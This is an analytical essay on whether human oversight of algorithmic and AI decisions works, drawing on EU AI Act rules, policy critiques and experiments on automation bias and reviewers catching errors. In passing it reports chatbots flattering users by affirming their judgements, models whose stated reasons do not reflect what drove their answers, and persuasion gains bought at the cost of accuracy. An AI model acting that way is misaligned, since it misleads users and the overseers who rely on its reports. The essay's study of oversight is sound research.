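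A regulator cannot tell whether human oversight works by counting how often officials override a model. Suppose a model flags 1,000 applications and 100 of the flags are wrong. One official overrides 100 flags and corrects 90 errors. Another overrides 100 at random and corrects about 10. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent, but the second official leaves about 90 people under false suspicion. To learn whether the overrides were right, the regulator may have to investigate the same files again.

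### New dates and unfinished standards

No deployer has to meet these duties yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply to most of them on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July and delayed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and public benefits, the new date is 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026) to 2 August 2028 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*).

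The European Commission justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards. It had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by August 2025, but they missed the deadline. The standards are voluntary, but following them can give companies a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the standards' subjects. A draft standard, prEN 18229-3, covers it together with transparency, and the Serbian standards institute approved a project to adopt the draft in March 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026). Until the bodies finish the standards and courts hear cases, nobody can say with much confidence what "effective" oversight requires.

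### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by the main principle in each.

| Approach | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | A Canadian directive under which a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
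| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on government use of facial recognition |

He found the documents by searching recent legislation, academic work, news reports and material from the vendors and managers of certain tools. Ten of the 14 documents in the middle row concern criminal justice risk scores or one child-welfare tool, all in the United States. The figures therefore do not show how common each approach is worldwide, but they do show that lawmakers in many countries gave a human reviewer a central role.

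Green placed the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act among the seven stricter policies, which suggest that an overseer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Articles 14 and 26 of the final Act cover the first two in some detail, but contain little on the third beyond the warning about automation bias.

### Two flaws in oversight policies

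Green argues that the first flaw is that the evidence does not support the belief that people can do this job. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial government systems, because a person already makes the final decision in them. The restrictions can also be avoided by adding a person who reviews decisions in name only. Twelve of the policies let people request human intervention, but only after a decision has harmed them.

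Policies that emphasise discretion assume that people will overrule the algorithm when it is wrong. Most of the experiments and field studies that Green cites found that people often overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Requiring "meaningful" input does not solve this, because judges and officials can usually overrule an algorithm already, and explanations sometimes make people trust its mistakes more. Green acknowledges one study in which child-welfare staff caught many of a faulty tool's errors.

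Oversight is also difficult because agencies usually adopt an algorithm for its better predictions, and then ask the staff it outperforms to check them. Green borrows this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation can leave the human supervisor with an impossible task. The argument is persuasive when the official and the algorithm have the same information, but less so when the official knows something missing from the algorithm's data, such as that an applicant missed an appointment because she was in hospital. An official who is less accurate on average could still correct errors caused by the missing information.

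The second flaw is that a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that officials must often overrule to keep it safe. He finds the same problem in the Loomis case. The justices praised risk scores but accepted one because it had made no difference to the sentence, even though scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

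Agencies can also describe the same tool differently depending on the audience. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Green adds that even a perfect reviewer would not make every system acceptable. Someone who caught every false match in a facial recognition system would prevent wrongful arrests, but the surveillance would continue and might become harder to oppose. Green supports his claim about the second flaw with examples and reasoning, but does not measure whether oversight policies lead agencies to adopt more algorithms or worse ones.

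### The moral crumple zone

Green also argues that oversight policies shift blame from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls the position of these staff a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the system and those responsible for it.

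Green's main example comes from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The police chief later said on television that facial recognition had not failed and that the investigation had been sloppy. By then the department had disciplined the detective and his commanding officer.

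But the department's leaders had chosen the system despite local opposition, and the chief had said it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department used it almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects. Green therefore holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers.

The example fits Elish's idea only in part, because the detective could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest. Green accepts that operators should not be immune from blame. He wants their responsibility to depend on whether the agency should have been using the system and whether it could reasonably expect them to catch the system's mistakes.

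*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar view through a more technical argument, and warns that the law should avoid making scapegoats of human reviewers. It uses the theory of computation to distinguish arrangements in which a person only monitors the software, takes a single action at the end, or interacts with it throughout. Someone who can only approve or reject a finished recommendation cannot ask for a missing document. If the recommendation is wrong for that reason, the designer is more to blame than the reviewer. According to the paper, British and EU law focus on arrangements that may not always achieve what lawmakers want.

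The AI Act partly answers Green's concern about blame, because Articles 14 and 26 place the legal duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer. A regulator could ask the Detroit police why they bought the system and how they trained the detective, but the Act would not stop a police chief from publicly blaming the detective.

### The missing loop

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" because decision systems, unlike an engineer's control loop, do not return results to the person in charge. They add that early writers on automation distinguished monitoring from control. For example, someone could monitor all of a welfare algorithm's outputs without affecting its decisions.

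The stop button in Article 14 comes from the same engineering tradition as the "human in the loop", though the article does not use the word "loop". The button helps when the operator can see the danger coming, but a wrong benefit decision gives no visible warning, and stopping the software might only delay everyone's payments.

Wilson and colleagues find a genuine loop in interactive machine learning, where people correct a model's answers and the model learns from the corrections. But the people are there to train the model, and the systems described are not close to being used for consequential decisions. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether any "human in the loop" is helping to train the system or to make decisions.

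The lack of feedback is partly due to how offices are organised. A welfare office could send each official the outcome of appeals against her decisions, or reopen a random sample of her files and tell her what she missed. Either would create a modest version of the loop in "human in the loop". She would hear months later and never learn about most of her mistakes, but she could at least correct a bad habit.

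### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, under which an agency would have to justify a high-stakes algorithm and win public approval before using it. He does not want agencies to abandon algorithms or leave them to operate alone.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate. It first checks for "red lines", uses that Green argues the law should forbid however accurate the system is, such as facial recognition and predictive policing. For any other use, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the task, and its code, training data and development are open to examination. The tests become stricter as the consequences of an error become more serious.

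| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

COMPAS would probably belong in the bottom right-hand corner, even with a warning to the judge, because sentencing needs discretion and the vendor keeps the formula secret.

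If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green proposes laboratory experiments with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the tool. After adopting the tool, the agency should keep monitoring how staff use it, including whether they override it differently for different racial groups. He found no existing policy that required such tests before an algorithm went into use.

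The second stage is approval by the public or an elected body. For cities, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. They publish a report, and the council discusses it at a public meeting before accepting or rejecting the proposal. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments from the public and explains how the final rule responds to them.

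These procedures give the public very different amounts of power. The Cambridge council can reject an agency's proposal. Under notice and comment, the agency that wants the algorithm also makes the final decision, although a court may later find that it ignored the comments. In both cases the agency writes the supporting report, so it has some of the same incentives as an employer that chooses its own auditor. An independent body could check the evidence, but Green does not include one in his scheme.

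Testing could be a considerable burden. Suppose officials decide 80 per cent of test cases correctly on their own, and the agency hopes an algorithm will raise this to 83 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, the agency would need about 2,600 decisions with the algorithm and 2,600 without. At 50 test cases each, that takes more than 100 officials. A national tax office could run a trial of this size, but a small town could not. Towns could share a trial, though Green notes that officials' responses to an algorithm depend on local conditions. He limits the scheme to high-stakes uses, which reduces the burden but requires someone to decide which uses count as high-stakes.

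Public approval also does not guarantee a good result. Most voters might support a fraud model whose mistakes fall on a minority, as the Dutch childcare model's did. Red lines are Green's main protection against this, but legislators have to draw them, and he complains that the AI Act proposal contained only a minimal set. Courts could still strike down an approved system that broke discrimination law. If they did not, Green's own objection to human reviewers would apply here too, because a favourable vote could give a harmful system more legitimacy than a reviewer would. The advantage is that elected representatives would have approved the system openly, on published evidence, and voters could hold them to account.

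The scheme could also leave people with poor human decisions, because an agency must prove that an algorithm helps but need not prove that its caseworkers are fair without one. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its procedures in other ways.

### Individual justice

Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist, defends human judgement on grounds that do not depend on accuracy. He uses "individual justice" to mean assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. An algorithm has to generalise, because it treats people alike when their recorded data are alike. Suppose a benefits model penalises anyone who has missed three appointments. A designer could add an exception for hospital stays, but no designer can anticipate every circumstance, and the next applicant may have missed hers to care for a dying parent. A person can recognise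 that reason even if nobody wrote it into the system.

This partly answers the first flaw Green identifies. Many of his studies measure how well people predict an outcome, such as a new arrest, but an official who excuses the applicant is deciding what is fair and may not be predicting anything. But this does not show that officials will notice the dying parent when they see a high score. Some of Green's studies suggest that a risk score makes people pay more attention to risk and less to everything else.

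Green and Binns also agree on more than this contrast suggests. Green cites Binns to support the view that some decisions need human discretion, and concludes that governments should often keep algorithms out of those decisions. Binns's argument therefore supports human judgement more strongly than it supports adding a reviewer to an algorithm, and it does not address the second flaw.

### Making the overseer's job workable

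Researchers who study the design of work and automated systems have examined what conditions a reviewer needs. Green discusses several promising ideas from this research, including making people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's recommendation. An official who has already formed a view can compare it with the recommendation. Wilson and colleagues cite a similar approach from aviation, "management by consent", in which the automation needs the pilot's agreement before it acts. The pilot therefore has to stay aware of the situation, whereas someone who only watches a system can lose track of what is happening.

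Some safeguards can discourage the independent judgment they are meant to protect. Allegheny County, for example, requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override its child-welfare tool. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the tool easier than disagreeing. Requiring reasons for a sample of agreements as well would reduce the imbalance.

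Better working conditions cost money. If the bank employee from the earlier example took ten minutes to read each file before seeing the score, she could review 48 in an eight-hour day. The bank would need more than six employees to review its 300 refusals, which might remove much of the saving from automation.

This research addresses the first flaw most directly, since it treats poor oversight as a problem that better design might reduce. Green agrees that some improvement is likely and calls how much is possible an open empirical question, but he doubts that training and design can remove the problem. Giving overseers a workable job also makes it fairer to hold them responsible, though it does not justify using a system that should not exist.

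### Distrust as a design principle

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts much of Green's evidence and proposes to design oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail. They may lack competence or have bad incentives, for example when a manager rewards speed. Laux borrows from democratic theory the idea that institutions earn trust by planning for abuse of power, as democracies do with elections, courts and term limits.

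Laux's version for AI has six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's power, legal accountability and transparency. A welfare office might have to publish test results for its reviewers, have panels make some decisions, and let applicants appeal to someone outside the office. An outside auditor would serve for a limited period, so it would have less reason to please its client.

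The principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who must leave after three years may have only just learned how the system works. Laux also doubts that the two-person rule for biometric matches would improve group judgment, since two people are too few for their errors to cancel out. The rule is easier to defend as a veto, because either reviewer can prevent action on a false match.

His proposal addresses the second flaw better than the first. Appeals and legal liability can reach beyond the person who approved the decision, and published test results would make it harder to claim effective oversight without evidence. He himself thinks the principles deal more reliably with bad incentives than with incompetence. He also points out that Green's scheme is harder to apply to fairness. An agency can test whether reviewers prevent injuries, but people disagree about what counts as a fair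 decision, so a report could make fairness seem more certain than it is.

### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that both the AI Act and much of the research focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. She draws on sociological studies of fields such as radiology, policing and law, which found that expertise develops through interaction between people. An official's ability to question a score would then depend on relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected by the official's decisions.

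A caseworker who is unsure about a family might normally ask a colleague. A precise-looking score can make asking seem unnecessary, and over time she may lose the habit and some of the judgement she gained from it. Banks also cites a study in which leading chatbots affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did. The study supports her concern about officials who consult chatbots, but it has less bearing on fraud scores, which involve no such flattery.

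Banks also wants developers to study the workplace, and professionals to help choose data, monitor models and decide how to use the results. An official who keeps seeing the same mistake could then get the model corrected instead of overriding it one file at a time. That would return attention to the people who design the system, as Green wants when he objects to blaming front-line staff. Her theory is also a reason for caution about experiments that test reviewers on their own, because officials in a good team might catch errors they would miss alone. Banks does not test whether teams with better relationships catch more errors.

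## Experiments on whether people catch an algorithm's errors

A reviewer can catch many of an algorithm's errors and still make its decisions worse overall. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. An official corrects 40 per cent of the wrong decisions but also reverses 5 per cent of the 950 right ones. She removes 20 errors and adds about 48, so the total rises from 50 to about 78.

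### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on three quantities: the algorithm's error rate (*e*), the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, or catch rate (*c*), and the share of right decisions that she wrongly reverses, or false-reversal rate (*f*). After review, the share of wrong decisions is:

*e − (e × c) + (1 − e) × f*

Review therefore reduces errors only if:

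*e × c > (1 − e) × f*

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, and the right side is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the official's catch rate would have to be more than 19 times her false-reversal rate for the left side to be larger, and it is only 8 times as high.

The same official would improve a worse algorithm. If 200 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, she would correct 80 and spoil 40, reducing the number of wrong decisions to 160. She breaks even when the algorithm gets one decision in nine wrong. If an agency buys a more accurate algorithm, its reviewers may therefore start to introduce more errors than they correct, even though they work as they did before.

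The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which they often aren't. Suppose the official's 20 corrections all save families from a wrongful refusal, and her 48 mistakes all give money to people who do not qualify. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, her corrections count for 60 and her mistakes for 48, so the agency should keep her. But choosing that weighting is a political decision.

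### Sensitivity and threshold

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the overseer's job with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. The theory distinguishes an overseer's sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her threshold, meaning how suspicious she must be before she reverses an output.

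In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for right outputs and a second curve of the same width, further along the scale, for wrong ones. The distance between the two peaks is her sensitivity:

*sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-reversal rate)*

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For the official in the example, the sensitivity is −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.39. If it stays the same and only her threshold changes, the results for 1,000 decisions with 50 errors are:

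| Threshold | Catch rate | False-reversal rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 71% | 20% | 35 | 190 | 205 |
| Medium, as in the example | 40% | 5% | 20 | 48 | 78 |
| High | 12% | 0.5% | 6 | 5 | 49 |

Telling this official to be more vigilant would lower her threshold for intervening, so she would catch more errors but reverse many more right decisions. If she were told to intervene only when nearly certain, she would reverse almost no right decisions but catch very few errors. A large improvement requires greater sensitivity, which might come from better information, more time or more knowledge of the subject. An official who caught 80 per cent of errors and reversed 2 per cent of right decisions would leave only 29 errors.

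*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The academy group was less prone to automation bias, and the study recommends training in decision-making and in AI. But it warns that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good. An agency that measures only one of the two could mistake a lower threshold for accepting or rejecting advice for better judgement.

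### Risk scores, stereotypes and bad advice

Some of the best-known early experiments concern risk scores in criminal justice. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked 554 people, recruited online, to predict how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Only some saw an algorithm's risk score, and they still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The score tended to raise their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

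A second study by Green and Chen in the same year added loan decisions and tried several ways of presenting the algorithm's advice. The advice made people's predictions more accurate, but no presentation taught them when to rely on it or removed the racial bias in how they used it. In signal detection terms, participants had little sensitivity to the algorithm's mistakes. The participants were not judges, and field studies of judges have had more mixed results.

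Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied public administration in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' jobs, using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers looked for automation bias, which they defined as following the algorithm despite warning signs from other sources. They also looked for selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the teacher's group.

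In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. The same was true in the second, with 904 participants, but there people showed selective adherence, following advice more often when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither bias.

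The researchers ran the third experiment shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible and would be encouraging, because it would mean officials can learn to resist the pattern. But civil servants differ from other people in many ways, and the experiment cannot show how long any effect of the scandal would last. The absence of automation bias also does not prove that people catch errors, since they could trust an algorithm and an expert equally and trust both too much.

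Experience with a bad algorithm may not do much to help people catch its errors. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on human oversight, cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. The same article accepts that oversight can work, citing drivers who took over from autonomous cars and users who spotted chatbots' factual errors. Child-welfare workers have also corrected a faulty score.

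In most experiments, participants see only a few facts about a stranger, and the algorithm has already used all of them. By contrast, a driver can see an approaching lorry, and a chatbot user may already know the fact that the chatbot gets wrong.

### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Any single experiment may depend on an unusual task or group of people, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of many in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* From 5,126 papers, they kept 74 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. These papers described 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and supplied 370 separate results.

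Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. This allows a comparison between, say, a test of diagnosis and a test of spotting fake reviews. They then used two baselines:

- Compared with people working alone, people working with AI did better (*g* = 0.64, a medium to large gain).
- Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.23, a small loss).

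Each baseline is relevant to a different practical question. A court that must have a judge wants to know whether a score helps the judge, and the first result suggests that AI advice usually does help. A lender that already has working software wants to know whether adding a loan officer would improve its decisions, and the second result suggests that it often wouldn't, at least on the measures researchers used.

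The average hides large differences. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that gave people the same kind of help with different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
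| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 cases in both tasks. With the birds, human involvement cut the errors to 10, so people corrected at least 17 of the 27. With the hotel reviews, errors rose to 31, so people changed at least four right answers to wrong ones, and probably more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, which amounts to greater sensitivity.

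Wilson and colleagues conclude from this pattern that a better model may lead to a poorer outcome from the combination of human and AI. More precisely, the combination may fall further behind the AI alone, even if the combined decisions improve. The arithmetic supports this, because when the AI makes fewer errors, the reviewer has fewer to correct and more correct decisions to spoil.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost performance when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as most reviewers of algorithmic decisions do. The average was positive when people created open-ended work, such as text or images (*g* = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results, too few to rule out chance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

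Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation and showing them how confident the AI was, did not significantly improve the combination of person and AI on average. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) likewise describes the benefits of training and confidence scores as inconsistent. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers are expected to understand and correctly interpret a system's output, but these results suggest that showing them an explanation will not be enough.

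The meta-analysis covers only tasks that researchers chose to study, mostly in laboratories, and its latest experiments are from mid-2023. The results varied enormously, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only some of the variation. Because the meta-analysis measures task performance, it does not capture other reasons for having a person decide, such as Binns's argument about individual justice. Vaccaro and colleagues still recommend combining people and AI, but with the work divided so that each does the part it does better. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their small average gain could be due to chance.

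### Professionals and a discriminatory model

Overseers must check more than accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would stop a model from discriminating. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

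The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for a job or loan. To test how hard the applicants worked, the researchers had them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To test whether they repaid, the researchers gave each applicant 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and let them return any amount. The researchers then knew who had worked hard and who had repaid.

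They used these data to train two versions of a model for each setting. The "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some saw the fair version's recommendations, and the rest saw the generic version's. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers warned the group using the generic version that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

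The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic and fair versions, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one from discriminating. The fair version reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Participants overrode it to suit preferences they had stated before seeing any applicants, when Germans tended to say they preferred Germans and Italians that they preferred Italians.

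Two summaries of the project seem to conflict on how much the AI influenced participants. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre team that publicised the work, wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that they followed the discriminatory and fair versions equally. In an early abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen between the two applicants at random. The advice may therefore have had little influence, but participants gave the discriminatory version as much weight as the fair one.

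The payments may have encouraged this. The professionals earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and the generic version was more accurate on the researchers' data (92 per cent against 85 per cent for the loan task). Following a discriminatory recommendation could therefore earn them more. Real employers and banks create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put the company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations.

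A hiring experiment at the University of Washington found that AI suggestions had a stronger influence. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and names or memberships signalled their race. People tended to reproduce the AI's bias. They may have relied on the suggestions because nothing else separated the qualified candidates, whereas the European participants had income, education and interview scores to consider.

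Errors can also be hard to define in such cases. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can prove that automation bias distorted a decision without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. A later test may reveal the correct heart diagnosis, but the correct loan decision depends partly on which definition of fairness applies, and it is unclear whether the bank's overseer must accept the one that the software's provider chose. The article concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only practical way to prove automation bias in court.

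### Physicians and a failing AI

Medicine offers a better test of error-catching because researchers can know the right diagnosis and the reviewers are experts. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent.

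If the first figure belongs to the first stage, as Neely's account implies, the physicians were less accurate than the AI while it worked well, making about 19 errors per 100 cases compared with its 10. In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so physicians could answer correctly only by rejecting its advice, which they evidently did more than half the time. But only six physicians (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Physicians could repeatedly disagree with the AI without concluding that it had broken down.

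The AI Act expects overseers to watch for anomalies and, if necessary, stop the system, but a person may see too few cases, or remember them too poorly, to notice a pattern. The organisation can compare thousands of decisions, and according to Neely, the researchers recommend controls at the organisational level.

Neely acknowledges that the task tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and that most real systems fail less abruptly. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and images in the last stage, so some of the final drop may be due to the confusing material rather than to trust in the AI.

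### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The trial also tested a remedy that Green and others consider promising, in which people form their own view before they see the algorithm's. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they accept advice. The remedy did not improve performance. In the final stage, the physicians who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians in the trial, chance may account for some of that gap.

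Earlier results were more favourable. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people chose a replacement for an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. The study found that these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which may tempt companies to remove them.

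In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses before they read an AI's suggestions. Their accuracy improved substantially after they read them. On the rarest diseases, their accuracy varied widely without the AI, but with it all five scored between 47 and 50 per cent. They sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. Accuracy also rose with a second way of using the AI, so the study does not show that deciding first caused the improvement.

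These findings are compatible if deciding first mainly makes people need a stronger reason to change their answer. That protects them from bad advice but also makes them more likely to reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how physicians often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions. The net effect would then depend on how often the reviewer's first answer is right. First answers may have been unusually poor in the trial's last stage, where the sounds and images were mismatched.

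*To Trust or to Think* measured whether people followed wrong advice, while the trial measured how often physicians were right. A design can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, so an agency considering the technique should measure how often its own staff, working on its own cases, overturn correct advice as well as how often they catch errors.

### Override rates in the field

Outside the laboratory, researchers often know only how often staff override the algorithm. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they received, and Catalonia uses a tool to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Staff in both systems reportedly overrode only a small percentage of results. Critics often read a low override rate as evidence of rubber-stamping.

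It may be, but an excellent reviewer of an excellent algorithm would also override very little. The expected override rate is:

*(e × c) + (1 − e) × f*

If an algorithm is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, staff who correct every error and leave every right decision alone will override it in 1 per cent of cases. If it is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and staff override 1 per cent, they caught at most one error in 20. The highest possible share of errors caught is the override rate divided by the error rate. A low override rate is therefore evidence of poor oversight only if someone has independently established that the algorithm's error rate is much higher.

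The override count can also miss human influence. An official who disagrees with a score might keep changing answers on the form until the software gives the result she wants, and the records would show no override. She might also accept the score but use her discretion later, for example by granting an extra appointment. Conversely, staff may override often because managers have told them to save money, whatever the facts of the case.

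Wilson and colleagues plan to survey practitioners about how often they override AI and to observe them at work. Observation could reveal these hidden adjustments, but not whether the overrides were right.

### Reviewing general-purpose AI

Nearly all these experiments gave the reviewer a simple recommendation, such as a score or a diagnosis. Public bodies now also use general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise evidence, draft reports and assess cases. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing not yet peer-reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review does not work for many of these tasks.

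They accept that review can work for a narrow tool. When a model produces a risk score with a known error rate, an officer does not have to repeat its calculation. She adds information the model lacked and decides whether the score still makes sense. A general-purpose model instead writes the analysis she would have written. To find out whether it omitted anything important, she must know the correct analysis or work it out herself. The agency then saves little time, but unless she does this she has not really checked the model's work.

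Suppose an officer needs an hour to read a case file and 20 minutes to summarise it. A model writes the summary in seconds. She can check its names, dates and quotations in ten minutes by looking up the relevant pages, which saves 70 minutes. But if the model omitted an earlier report of violence, nothing in the summary will lead her to it. To rule out such an omission, she must read the whole file, and then she saves only the 20 minutes of writing.

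Good prose makes the problem worse, because a well-written assessment seems to explain how the software reached its conclusion, whereas a score of 8 out of 10 leaves that open. Relins and Birks cite research showing that the reasons a model gives often do not reflect what determined its answer. They also cite a study with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An officer therefore cannot judge a model's conclusion by how well it is argued, as she might judge a colleague's.

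Relins and Birks go too far if they mean that checking always takes as much effort as doing the work. A reader can confirm a quotation much faster than she could have found it, and a programmer can run tests on code she did not write. Relins and Birks answer the point about code with research in which programs that passed their tests were often still unfit for use. Their argument is strongest for omissions and emphasis, which cannot be checked quickly. They did not measure how well officers review such texts, and the experiments in the meta-analysis ended too early to be strong evidence about current models. The meta-analysis's positive average for creative tasks measures the quality of what people and AI produced together, not whether people noticed the AI's mistakes.

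The usual answer is to require closer review when the stakes are high. Relins and Birks object that officials may not know the stakes in advance. For example, a summary of an incident can look like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later use it to decide whether a child is at risk.

AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software, raise a further difficulty because their mistakes can take effect before anyone reads about them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose separating the model that suggests an action from the mechanism that authorises it. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk actions would need confirmation from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk actions would need independent verification. This would save reviewers' attention for the actions that need it, but someone must first classify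 the risk correctly, which brings back the problem that Relins and Birks describe.

### Testing reviewers and redesigning their work

Neely proposes that agencies measure reviewers' performance directly by inserting known errors into the decisions they review and counting how many they catch. An agency must also count how many correct decisions reviewers reverse, since an official who rejected everything would catch every inserted error.

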